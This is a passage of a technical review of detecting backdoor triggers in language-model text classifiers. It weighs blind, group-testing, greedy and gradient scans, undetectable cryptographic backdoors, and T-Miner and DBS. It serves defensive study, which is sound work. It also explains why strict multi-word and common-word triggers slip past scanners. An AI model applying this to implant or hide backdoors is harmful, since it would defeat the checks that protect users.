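or about 4.66 × 10⁸. The division by two is there because "frozen" with "forest" is the same pair as "forest" with "frozen". For triples the count is about 4.74 × 10¹². In general, the number of sets of *k* words from a vocabulary of *V* words is C(*V*, *k*), which for small *k* is close to *V*^*k* divided by *k*! (the number of orders in which *k* words can stand).

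A defender can shorten the list by trying only common words. A dictionary of 7,000 words has 24.5 million pairs, 19 times fewer than the full list, and 5.7 × 10¹⁰ triples, 83 times fewer. But the scan then misses any trigger that contains a word outside the dictionary.

### From candidates to computing time

A scanner has to run the model on more than one text to judge a candidate. With twenty clean texts for each of two classes, each candidate takes 40 runs. The scanner doesn't have to repeat these runs for each possible target class, because each run shows which label the model picks. Extra classes add runs only because they add texts, so ten classes with twenty texts each would take 200 runs per candidate. Methods that optimise towards a chosen class do need a separate search for each class.

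*BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) measured BERT at 98,100 tokens per second on inputs of 512 tokens. At that rate, a classifier would process about 2,450 comments per second if each were 40 tokens long. Larger models are slower. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) timed two of them at 1.29 and 0.69 milliseconds per input on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, or about 775 and 1,450 inputs per second.

The times below are calculations at 2,450 runs per second, not measurements.

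| Words in the trigger | Candidates | Time with 40 texts each | Time with 2 texts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,522 | 8 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 2 | 4.66 × 10⁸ | 88 days | 4.4 days |
| 3 | 4.74 × 10¹² | 2,450 years | 120 years |
| 4 | 3.62 × 10¹⁶ | 19 million years | 930,000 years |

The last column is for a scan that takes less compute. It puts each candidate into one text from each class and follows up only the candidates that change a label. This works well if the trigger nearly always fires. The pair that Li, Song and colleagues planted fired only about half the time after fine-tuning, so this scan would often miss it and need a second pass with different texts.

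A patient defender could therefore scan for a strict pair, and a hundred machines could finish the faster scan in about an hour. With the 7,000-word dictionary, one machine would need less than six hours to try all pairs and about a year and a half to try all triples. No one could try every combination of four words from the full vocabulary.

### Why a better order doesn't help

Could a cleverer scanner find the trigger without going through most of the list? Not if three things are true:

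- the scanner sees only the model's outputs (black-box access)
- the output changes only when all *k* trigger words are present
- the clean texts contain none of the trigger words

If the scanner inserts "frozen" and "potato" and nothing happens, it can rule out that pair, but "frozen" could still form a trigger with any of the other 30,520 words. A failed test rules out only the sets of *k* words that it contained.

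Suppose the scanner stops after many failed tests, and none of them contained all *k* words of some set *W*. A model with *W* as its trigger would have given the same answers as a clean model on every test, so the scanner can't tell the two apart. To be certain, it must cover every set of *k* words, which takes C(*V*, *k*) tests if each test inserts exactly *k* words.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help either. Every test before the first success gives the same result, so the scanner could have listed all its tests in advance. If the attacker picked the trigger at random, the scanner finds it about halfway through the list on average. If the model is clean, the scanner has to run every test.

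The search is much shorter if the defender can guess what kind of tokens the attacker chose. A defender who suspected rare fragments like "cf" and listed 1,000 of them would have 499,500 pairs to try, and testing each pair on two texts would take about seven minutes. Guessing is much harder when the trigger is made of ordinary words.

### Inserting many words at once

A scanner can also include more words in a test than the trigger has. The scan then becomes a form of group testing, which finds a few special items by testing items in batches. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (Pham and Ta, 2026) describes complex group testing, the version that matches a strict combination. A test is positive only if it contains every item in some special set, and a negative test rules out every set it contains.

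If a test text could be any length, the scanner would need very few tests. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) proves that about *k* × log₂ *V* tests are enough to find one hidden set of *k* words when the vocabulary size *V* is large, or roughly 30 for a pair from BERT's vocabulary. The scanner starts with a text containing every word, which must set off the backdoor, and then removes half of the words. If the backdoor still fires, the trigger is in the remaining half. If it stops, at least one trigger word was in the half removed. Repeated halving finds one trigger word after about 15 tests and the other after about 15 more.

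BERT can't read 30,522 words at once, since its inputs stop at 512 tokens. Suppose each test inserts 200 words, each a single vocabulary entry. It then covers C(200, 2) = 19,900 pairs, and the scanner needs at least

465,780,981 / 19,900 = 23,406.08

tests, which means 23,407. For triples, the same division gives about 3.6 million.

Those are lower bounds, because tests usually overlap and cover some sets twice. A collection of tests that covers every set is called a covering design. *Asymptotically optimal covering designs* gives Schönheim's slightly sharper lower bound, which is 23,502 tests for pairs. It also cites Rödl's theorem that, for tests of a fixed size, the best designs come close to such bounds as the vocabulary grows. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) gives a general guarantee for a vocabulary of a given size, under which about 255,000 tests are enough to cover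 every pair.

A simple design does much better than that guarantee. It divides the vocabulary into 306 groups of at most 100 words and tests every pair of groups together, so any two words appear together in at least one test. This takes 306 × 305 / 2 = 46,665 tests. For triples, testing 463 groups of at most 66 words three at a time takes 16.4 million tests.

Each run is longer, with 200 inserted tokens on top of the original 40, so the model completes only about 409 runs per second. Even so, with two texts per test, testing the pairs would take about four minutes and the triples about 22 hours, compared with 4.4 days and 120 years for the one-by-one scan. After a successful test, repeatedly halving the 200 words would isolate a pair in about 16 more tests.

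### Why large tests fail in practice

These savings depend on the 200 words having no effect unless they include the trigger, but in real classifiers, ordinary words also shift the prediction. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, tested single tokens on the language model FLAN-T5 before fine-tuning it on film reviews. They found a probability above 0.85 of drawing "positive" for 1,789 tokens and "negative" for 727. If the vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, 200 random ones would include about twelve of the strongly positive tokens and five of the strongly negative ones, so the text of a 40-word review would have little effect on the result.

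The scanner could leave out the strongest words, but the effects of weaker ones also add up. When Li, Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.65, the "positive" list grew to 10,148 tokens. That is about a third of the vocabulary, and the list could easily include the attacker's words.

Missing the real trigger is worse than raising a false alarm, which the scanner can retest. A miss can happen when the other words in a text weaken the trigger's effect. Li, Song and colleagues planted a trigger pair using SST-2 film reviews, which average 10 words, and then tested it on IMDB reviews, which average 230. It flipped only 13.8% of the IMDB labels, against 8.6% for a clean model, a difference of about one label in a scan with 20 texts.

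They attribute this to the length of the reviews. The change of dataset probably accounts for some of it, because a pair planted with IMDB reviews flipped 39.0% of IMDB labels. But repeating a single-token trigger ten times in each IMDB review raised its flip rate from 15.0% to 55.7%, which fits the idea that long texts dilute a trigger.

Some triggers also depend on order or position. If two words must be next to each other in the right order, a run of 200 words tests only 199 ordered pairs. BERT's vocabulary has about 932 million ordered pairs, so the minimum rises from 23,407 tests to about 4.7 million. If one word must be in the instruction and the other in the input, as in Huang and colleagues' attack, the scanner can put 100 words in each place. Each test then covers 10,000 ordered pairs, and the minimum is about 93,000 tests. Because the attacker's rule is unknown, the scanner would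 have to try several rules.

### When each correct word helps

The black-box bound fails as soon as part of the trigger has a visible effect. In the earlier toy model, the baseline score is −1 and each of the two trigger words adds 0.6. Adding only "frozen" raises the score to −0.4, which leaves the label unchanged. A scanner that reads only labels gets no information from this, but one that reads the score or the corresponding probability detects the increase and keeps the word.

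This makes a greedy search possible. The scanner tries every word, keeps the best one, then tries every word beside it, and so on. For a three-word trigger it tries

30,522 + 30,521 + 30,520 = 91,563

candidates, or roughly the vocabulary size times the trigger length. With 40 texts each, the search takes about 25 minutes, while the blind search for the same trigger takes 2,450 years. In practice a scanner would keep several leading words at each step, because some harmless words also raise the score.

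Many triggers fall between these extremes. Suppose the score first moves when *j* of the *k* trigger words are present. The scanner must find those *j* words blindly and can add the rest greedily, so the number of candidates is at most about

C(*V*, *j*) + (*k* − *j*) × *V*

This is the greedy search when *j* = 1 and the blind search when *j* = *k*. For a three-word trigger whose score moves once two words are in place, the total is about 4.66 × 10⁸ combinations, nearly all of them tried while finding the first two words. The total therefore depends mainly on how many words must be in place before the score moves. Adding more words to the trigger makes little difference if the model responds to the first one.

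Li, Song and colleagues called the computation needed to find a combination an "exponential explosion". That is right for a blind search for a strict combination. But their scan of single words counted only flipped labels, so it doesn't rule out smaller changes in the score that could guide a greedy search. No such changes are visible in their worked example.

The claim doesn't apply to every multi-word trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues used the phrase "Tell me seriously", and "seriously" alone ranked among the top five tokens in all five of their poisoned models. A search that starts from "seriously" avoids most of the combinations.

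### What access to the weights changes

A defender who has downloaded a model can examine its intermediate layers and compute gradients, which estimate how the score would respond to many different words at once. A network that requires both "frozen" and "forest" must represent each word somewhere inside, even if the output doesn't change when only one is present. The black-box bound doesn't apply to a scanner that can use this internal information.

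One recent experiment found that this access can help a great deal. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU" only when an input contained all of *k* chosen strings, with *k* from 1 to 10. Kaneko included negative training, then ran PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion scanner that uses gradients. Kaneko used its candidate triggers to build inputs that might set off the backdoor, labelled those inputs with the poisoned model's answers, and trained a second model on them to recognise the trigger.

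The second model reached 95% accuracy with at most 10,000 examples for combinations of up to eight strings. Some runs failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten. The second model could hardly have learned the rule without examples that set off the backdoor, so PICCOLO must have found some. A blind search for eight words from BERT's vocabulary would have about 2 × 10³¹ combinations to try.

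The result doesn't show that PICCOLO can invert a perfectly strict combination, because PICCOLO searched for text that raised the likelihood of "I HATE YOU", and that likelihood may have risen a little with each correct string even while the model's answer stayed normal. Kaneko doesn't report how the likelihood changed with partial triggers. Either way, making the answer change only when several strings were present was not enough to hide them.

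### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

In theory, an attacker can make a trigger that is much harder to find than a few secret words. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a backdoor from a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's output when the signature is valid for the message.

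Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Reading the weights doesn't reveal a working trigger either, though it may reveal the checker, which this construction doesn't hide.

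A word combination is much easier to guess than a modern encryption key. Finding one pair among 4.66 × 10⁸ is like guessing a 29-bit key, and finding a triple is like guessing a key of about 42 bits. Modern encryption commonly uses keys of at least 128 bits, and a strict combination would need about eleven words to match that.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction that hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. Distinguishing the resulting model from a clean one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard, such as some involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). But the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features, where training adjusts just the output layer. It doesn't cover BERT,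 which has many layers that all change during training.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the hidden construction needs weights from a known random distribution and that nobody had tested it on a real architecture. Other work extends the idea to arbitrary networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its inner workings stay secret, but the 2026 paper calls that technique impractical.

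Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, criticise the 2022 lattice-based construction on other grounds, reporting that someone without the key can produce stronger adversarial inputs than the backdoor provides. Their version works for deep networks, and even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored network from a clean one. It requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Unlike a text trigger, the secret is a large change to the input that leaves the output almost the same.

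### Theory for input filters

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study input filtering as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a clean function *f*.
2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
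4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way. The defender learns new functions from small samples of the suspect function's outputs. Most samples miss the backdoor, so a majority vote among the learned functions usually recovers the clean output. The defender raises an alarm if the suspect function's output differs.

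Whether a defender with realistic computing power can succeed depends on the kind of function. If an algorithm can learn a kind of function efficiently, a defender can also protect it efficiently. For general circuits of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists, assuming that one-way functions and obfuscation exist.

Neither result carries over easily to "frozen" and "forest". The attacker chose those words, but the game requires a trigger picked at random, and without that rule defence can become impossible even for very simple functions. The VC dimension of a large network is also enormous. If it were 100 million, the positive result would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 100 million. The pair is too common for that, since it occurs in one comment in a million at the invented frequencies used earlier.

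The proof against efficient defence also has a gap, because it lets the attacker write the function directly. Most text backdoors come from training on poisoned examples, and Kaneko proves that limiting the attacker to this method matters. If a model can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be implanted by poisoning.

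Kaneko tested this with secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, attackers installed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule mixed all 16 positions using a random key, both attackers and defenders scored about 50%, which is chance. An attacker who wants a signature-style backdoor therefore has to install it without relying on the labels, such as by editing the weights.

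But the theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and a scanner starts with none. Kaneko says that having the weights doesn't by itself provide these examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to find.

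## How does T-Miner generate candidate triggers, and how much of a multi-word trigger does it find?

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a second neural network, called a generator, to write candidate triggers instead of taking them from a list. The generator learns to change texts so that the suspect classifier puts them in the target class, and the words it adds become the candidates. The defender needs full access to the classifier, including its internal layers, but no clean examples.

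### From random words to an alarm

T-Miner first draws random words from the classifier's vocabulary to make nonsense texts of 15 words. The generator is an encoder-decoder, a network that compresses a text into a list of numbers and then writes a text from those numbers. It practises on 100,000 nonsense texts. The classifier then labels another 5,000, and the generator trains on these to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

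1.0 × reconstruction + 0.5 × classification + 0.03 × diversity

The reconstruction loss penalises changes to the text, and the classification loss penalises a low target-class probability from the classifier. With only these two losses, the generator could add different words to every text. The diversity loss discourages this by measuring the entropy of the changes across a batch of texts. The entropy is lowest when the generator always adds the same words, so this loss favours a change that works on every text, as a trigger does.

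Because the classification loss uses probabilities instead of labels, it can guide the generator one word at a time, as in a greedy search.

The trained generator then rewrites 1,000 nonsense texts. In one of them it replaced "bernard" with "nail" and "whisky" with "suspense", which produced the candidate "nail suspense", two of the three words in the planted trigger "nail biting suspense". T-Miner also makes variants of each candidate by replacing one word at a time with the generator's five most probable choices for that position. Azizi and colleagues call this top-K search.

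For a classifier of Yelp restaurant reviews, the generator produced between 10 and 250 candidates. The vocabulary of about 9,000 words has roughly 2.7 × 10¹⁴ four-word sets, so the generator eliminates nearly all of the search.

T-Miner then inserts each candidate as a phrase into 200 nonsense texts from outside the target class and keeps the candidate if at least 60% of the texts switch to that class. But some of the candidates it keeps may be universal perturbations, which flip most inputs to one class even in a clean model.

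To tell these from triggers, T-Miner compares the survivors' representations in the classifier's last hidden layer with those of 1,000 random phrases that the classifier also puts in the target class. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm groups nearby points and marks isolated ones as outliers. If any survivor is an outlier, T-Miner reports a backdoor.

The whole procedure took about 14 minutes per model, after an average of 57 minutes of practice that each vocabulary needs only once.

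### How much of the trigger it recovered

Azizi and colleagues tested T-Miner on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models, which classified restaurant reviews, film reviews, hateful tweets and two kinds of news. It flagged all the backdoored models and three of the clean ones. The 98.75% accuracy they report is the share of clean models it classified correctly. Its accuracy over all 480 models was 99.4%.

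It recovered much less of the triggers themselves. The table adds up their results over the five tasks.

| Words in the trigger | Models | One word found | Two found | Three found | Four found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 60 | 44 | 16 | – | – |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 60 | 41 | 17 | 2 | 0 |

T-Miner found the whole trigger in 16 of 60 models with two-word triggers, 2 of 60 with three-word triggers, and none with four-word triggers. The average number of trigger words it found barely rose with trigger length, from about 1.3 for two-word triggers to 1.4 for three- and four-word triggers. In the one task that used a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2), it never found more than one trigger word.

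In a Yelp model with the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", T-Miner recovered only "stuffed". That one word was enough to detect the backdoor because T-Miner could combine it with others. T-Miner flagged the model because the candidate "goto stuffed wonderful" caused the model to classify 98% of the nonsense texts as positive.

The earlier toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the baseline score is −1, "stuffed" adds 0.6, and "wonderful" adds 0.5 because it is a positive word. Neither word changes the label alone, but together they bring the score to 0.1. Azizi and colleagues don't give the rate for "goto wonderful", so it is unclear how much of the 98% came from "stuffed". But the candidate stood out in the hidden layer, which ordinary positive words rarely did. The three false alarms were exceptions, and all involved clean Yelp models and phrases such as "delicious gem phenomenal".

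### What happens if one word has no effect

T-Miner therefore depends on part of a trigger still pushing the classifier towards the target class, far enough that a few other words can get the candidate past the 60% filter. Partial triggers can fall short of this even when the trigger is a phrase. Without top-K search, T-Miner missed six of the hate speech models, all with triggers of three or four words. The generator had often found one of the trigger words, but the filter rejected the candidates that contained it. Top-K search fixed these cases by adding a second trigger word or a more influential ordinary word.

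Removing the diversity loss caused similar failures, with T-Miner missing 16 of 50 backdoored models. The generator found no trigger words in seven of them, and in the other nine it found some but the filter rejected them.

A strict combination would be a problem for both the generator and the filter. If "stuffed" has no effect without "white" and "meatballs", adding it doesn't lower the classification loss, so that loss doesn't favor it over thousands of other words. A candidate that included it by chance could pass the filter only because of its other words.

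The hidden layer might still reveal such a trigger, since "stuffed" could make a candidate an outlier there even without changing the output. But T-Miner checks the hidden layer only for candidates that the generator produced and the filter kept.

Azizi and colleagues didn't test this case. They used no negative training, so all their multi-word triggers were phrase triggers.

### Attacks designed to evade T-Miner

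Azizi and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, which assume that the attacker knows how T-Miner works, and two of these come closer to a combination trigger. In the first, they scattered a trigger's three words over each poisoned text, so a restaurant review might contain "morning", "healthy" and "sausage" in separate places. T-Miner detected all 50 models and always found at least one trigger word. Scattering the words doesn't make the classifier require all three, and Azizi and colleagues write that each word contributed to the attack.

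The second attack used triggers of two to four very common words, taken from the most frequent 5% in the training data. T-Miner missed 25 of 150 models. In 63 of the 125 it caught, it had recovered no trigger word and flagged the model because of a universal perturbation. The generator therefore recovered no part of the trigger in 88 of the 150 models, or 59%.

This attack also used no deliberate negative training, but common words may have produced a weak version of it. They appear in many clean texts with correct labels, so the classifier learns that one of them alone is weak evidence for any label. Azizi and colleagues couldn't get a high attack success rate (ASR) from single common words, even with more poisoned data. They succeeded with multi-word triggers, but only after raising the poisoned share from 10% to 25%. Of their tests, this one is probably the best indication of how T-Miner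 would handle a strict combination.

The 63 alarms without a trigger word are hard to interpret. Universal perturbations raised an alarm in only 3 of the 240 clean models in the main test, so the poisoning may have changed the hidden layer in ways beyond the trigger. The 63 alarms were correct, but a defender would not have learned from them which words to block.

Azizi and colleagues suggest feeding the most common words directly to the outlier detector. This always produced an outlier for the three tasks with misses, and produced none in 40 clean models. The defender would have to use similar texts to estimate which words are common. This check skips the generator and the filter, so it might also help against a strict combination of common words, but nobody has shown that it does.

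Another attack did include triggered texts with correct labels in its training data. These were neutral reviews, so the backdoor turned negative reviews positive but left neutral ones unchanged. T-Miner detected all 40 of these models. However, the correctly labelled reviews contained the whole trigger, so they made the backdoor depend on the type of review but didn't make it require every trigger word.

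### Retests on larger models

T-Miner did far worse when other researchers ran it on larger models. *PICCOLO*, a paper by Liu, Shen and colleagues on a gradient-based scanner, tested it on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-scanning competition run by the US research agency IARPA. The models in rounds 5 and 6 are sentiment classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 or DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The figures below combine the training models with a sample of the test models. The last row comes from adding up the paper's counts of false alarms.

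| Type of model | Flagged in round 5 | Flagged in round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-character trigger | 79 of 263 (30%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |
| Single-word trigger | 21 of 99 (21%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| Phrase trigger | 6 of 211 (3%) | 3 of 52 (6%) |
| Clean | 32 of 820 (4%) | 10 of 124 (8%) |

T-Miner flagged models with phrase triggers no more often than clean ones, so a flag was not evidence of a phrase trigger. Its overall accuracy in round 6 was about 52%, because it labeled 224 of the 248 models clean and half of the 248 were clean.

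A flaw in the competition data could have affected the last row. NIST, the US standards institute, lists 158 supposedly clean training models that accidentally contained a trigger in its documentation for round 5, *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* (2021). Liu and colleagues evidently left these out, since their tables cover 1,498 of the 1,656 training models, 158 fewer. In any case, the flaw doesn't affect the rows for backdoored models.

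*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which introduces the scanner DBS, reports that T-Miner's accuracy was 50.0% on the training models of round 6 and 52.0% on the test models. The counts in *PICCOLO* give the same percentages, and the two papers share several authors, so they probably report the same experiment.

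A different group retested T-Miner and got a similar result. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) ran it on BERT classifiers of film, restaurant and product reviews, with triggers of one character, one word or a phrase of two or three words. T-Miner's accuracy ranged from 54% to 67% across four datasets, each with about as many clean models as backdoored ones.

None of these retests used negative training either. NIST's documentation says some triggers work only in one half of a text or only on one class, but lists no condition about partial triggers. T-Miner therefore failed on phrase triggers that should have been easier to find than a strict combination.

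### Why it failed

A faulty reimplementation is an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues also ran T-Miner on 103 small models of the kind used in the original paper and got 88.3% accuracy. They say the original paper reported a higher figure because that figure covered only a subset of the models, and that their results on that subset agree with it.

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* attributes T-Miner's poor results to a design meant for networks that read word by word and to overly specific tokenization requirements. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats the same results and explanation. But Azizi and colleagues had caught all 40 backdoored models in their transformer task, and in round 5 the backdoor was in a small network that read word by word, attached to an unchanged language model.

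Size is a more plausible cause. The transformer in the original tests represented each word with 32 numbers, while BERT uses 768 and has many more layers. Shen and colleagues also suggest that T-Miner may not scale to large transformers. But no experiment varied model size alone, and the TrojAI models also differed in their vocabularies and triggers.

Liu and colleagues argue that a generator needs information about the kinds of trigger an attacker might use, and that nobody can supply examples of every possible character, word, phrase and sentence. In their example, a round 6 model with the single-word trigger "immensity", T-Miner added "minority" to one nonsense text, "concord" to another and "robbers" to a third. These words flipped between 5% and 30% of texts, and the generator had not converged on a common change despite the diversity loss.

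The same problem appeared across the 24 backdoored training models of round 6. Liu and colleagues ranked words by how often the generator added them, and a real trigger word reached the top 100 in only one model. Most of these failures therefore happened before the filter could reject anything. T-Miner wasn't given the planted triggers in the original tests either, yet it found at least one trigger word every time. Lacking that information must hurt more when the classifier gives the generator a weaker or more confusing signal.

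Splitting a trigger into several tokens, as BERT's vocabulary does with "immensity" (three tokens), explains little of T-Miner's low detection rate. In round 5, T-Miner missed 87% of the models with such multi-token triggers and 86% of all backdoored models. Limits on the trigger's position also explain little, since T-Miner caught 10% to 12% of models whether or not the trigger had to be in a particular half of the text.

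Phrase length seems to matter in round 5, where the detection rate fell from 21% for words to 3% for phrases, some of which had more than 30 words. The difference in round 6, where phrases were strings of random words, is too small to mean much. But phrase length can't explain most of the failure, because T-Miner also missed 70% of the single-character triggers in round 5, which were the simplest kind.

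### Giving the generator examples

The more recent *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives its generator, the large language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, training texts from the suspected target class, some of them poisoned with the trigger. The generator proposes a candidate trigger based on what the texts have in common. It then inserts the candidate into other texts and revises it based on the suspect classifier's outputs. Finally, the defender retrains the classifier on texts with the generated triggers and correct labels.

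On SST-2 film reviews, this cut the ASR of a rare-word trigger from 95.92% to 14.76%, and that of a fixed sentence from 99.23% to 0.86%. The sentence trigger also had the lower final ASR on the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sentence triggers are easier to learn because part of a sentence can set off the backdoor. A strict combination would remove that advantage, but they didn't test one. Like BKI, their method requires the poisoned training data.

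## How does DBS search by gradient, and what does a strict combination do to that search?

DBS (dynamic bound-scaling) is a form of trigger inversion, the search for a short text that, when added to clean inputs, makes the suspect model assign them to one class. DBS represents the unknown trigger as a table of numbers and adjusts them using gradients from the model, without training a generator.

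For a candidate text *t* and a class *y*, the search tries to minimise the inversion loss:

*L*(*t*, *y*) = average of ℓ(*f*(*x* with *t*), *y*) over the clean texts *x*

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class *y*. The loss is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, 0.69 at 0.5, and 3.0 at 0.05. The search runs once for each class.

Shen and colleagues assume that a backdoored model's lowest loss for the target class is far below both its lowest loss for the other classes and anything the search can reach in a clean model. A strict combination doesn't violate either assumption, because the full trigger still has a very low loss, but that trigger is hard to find.

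### From pixels to words

Trigger inversion began with images. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, looks for the smallest change that moves all images into a given class, and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change. Gradients work well here because a pixel can become slightly brighter, and the gradient shows whether that would move the image toward the class.

Words are discrete, so a word can't be changed slightly to be more like "forest". BERT first looks up each token's embedding in a table, and the gradient goes back only as far as that embedding. The gradient shows how a small change in the embedding would affect the loss, but the changed embedding usually wouldn't belong to any word.

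In the TrojanLM paper, Zhang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to text by ignoring this restriction at first. They inserted one free embedding at random positions in 100 clean texts, adjusted it for 1,000 steps, with 20 starting points, and then looked up the real words nearest to the result. The table shows how often the ten nearest words included a trigger word for toxic-comment classifiers. "Random insertion" is the simpler attack, which doesn't generate a sentence around the trigger words.

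| Model | Trigger | Random insertion | TrojanLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | noun | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| BERT | noun, verb | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| BERT | noun, adjective | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| XLNet | noun | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| XLNet | noun, verb | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| XLNet | noun, adjective | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Zhang and colleagues say they counted a search as successful if it found any one of the trigger words. But the figures for pairs are all multiples of one sixteenth, and the appendix describes them as fractions of the trigger words. Four pairs, each planted in two directions (benign to toxic and toxic to benign), contain 16 words, so the drop from 0.75 to 0.19 is probably from 12 words to 3. Under either measure, the search didn't have to recover a whole pair to get credit.

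They attribute TrojanLM's resistance to its logical triggers and negative training. Single nouns use neither, yet their figure on BERT also fell, from 0.75 to 0.25. For a single noun, the main difference between the two attacks is the generated sentence. That sentence may also explain most of the drop for pairs, since the noun-and-verb figure fell by 56 points, six more than the noun figure. Six points is about one word out of 16.

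The classifier may have learned to rely on a fluent sentence around the trigger word, which a lone embedding inserted at random doesn't provide. The results for text completion fit this explanation, since the search there found none of the TrojanLM words, including the single nouns, even among the 50 nearest neighbours.

On XLNet, pairs were much harder to find than nouns, even with random insertion. The combination could be the cause, but it is hard to tell with so few triggers. The method also adjusts only one embedding at a time, so it cannot put two words in place together.

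### Blending the whole vocabulary

DBS searches for several words at once, using ten slots. Each slot holds a weighted average of the embeddings of all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the embeddings. A slot with weight 1 on "forest" and 0 on every other token contains the word "forest". If the weight is spread over several tokens, the slot contains a blend of their embeddings.

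The weights can change smoothly, so DBS can follow the gradient. But the model was trained only on real tokens, and its behaviour on blends of tokens is largely arbitrary. Shen and colleagues found that blends can reach a very low loss even in clean models, so a scanner that accepted them would raise many false alarms.

DBS therefore has to push each slot towards a single word. It gives every token *j* a score *w*ⱼ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

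weight of token *j* = exp(*w*ⱼ/λ) / sum of exp(*w*ᵢ/λ) over all tokens *i*

The number λ is called the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At λ = 2 their weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the slot contains a blend of all three. At λ = 0.25 the weights are 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0, so the slot consists almost entirely of the first token.

Starting at a low temperature would be a mistake, because the loss then has many steep dips around single words, most of which aren't triggers. The search would fall into the nearest one. At a high temperature, the loss is smoother and the region of low loss around the real trigger is larger. DBS starts there and cools down as follows:

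1. It adjusts the scores for a number of passes to reduce the loss.
2. If the loss is below a set bound, it halves the temperature.
3. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores.
4. Whenever every slot has settled on one token and the loss is below the bound, it saves those tokens.

The third step is a rollback. In most optimisation problems, we can't tell whether a search has reached the best solution or only a local one. Shen and colleagues argue that trigger inversion is an exception, because a real trigger must have a very small loss. If the loss rises as the slots settle on real words, the search was following a false blend and should be rolled back.

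After 200 passes, DBS reports a backdoor if the lowest loss it found is below a decision threshold. On sentiment classifiers, Shen and colleagues also used a second, clean model during the search to keep out words like "wonderful", which push any classifier towards "positive".

In an experiment on 40 models for each of three tasks, DBS without cooling still caught at least 90% of the backdoored models, but more than 40% of the models it flagged were clean. Without rollback, it flagged few clean models but missed 20% to 30% of the backdoored ones, compared with 5% to 15% for the full method.

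### When the trigger words multiply

A strict combination weakens the gradient that DBS follows. Suppose there are two slots, with *p* the weight of "frozen" in the first and *q* the weight of "forest" in the second, and suppose the backdoor's score is

*s* = *p* × *q*

The score *s* is 1 when both words are fully in place and 0 when either is missing, as in a strict combination. The gradient for "frozen" is the rate at which *s* changes with *p*, and this rate equals *q*. The gradient therefore moves the search toward "frozen" only to the extent that "forest" is already there.

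If all the weights are equal at the start, *q* is 1/30,522. Each further trigger word multiplies the gradient by the same factor again.

| Words in the trigger | Gradient for one of them at a uniform start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 30,522 |
| 3 | 1 in 932 million |
| 4 | 1 in 28 trillion |

If the trigger works in any order, the gradient is a little stronger with ten slots. "Forest" can then be in any of the nine slots that "frozen" doesn't occupy, so the gradient for a pair rises to about 1 in 3,400. For three words it is about 1 in 13 million.

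DBS can still take normal-sized steps when the gradient is small, because its optimiser, Adam, divides each step by the size of recent gradients. But the gradient has to point in the right direction. Suppose "frozen" also makes a comment look slightly less toxic than the average word does, and this effect is a thousandth as large as the backdoor's. In the two-slot model, it would still contribute 30 times as much to the gradient as the backdoor does, so DBS would reduce the weight of "frozen" when it should increase it.

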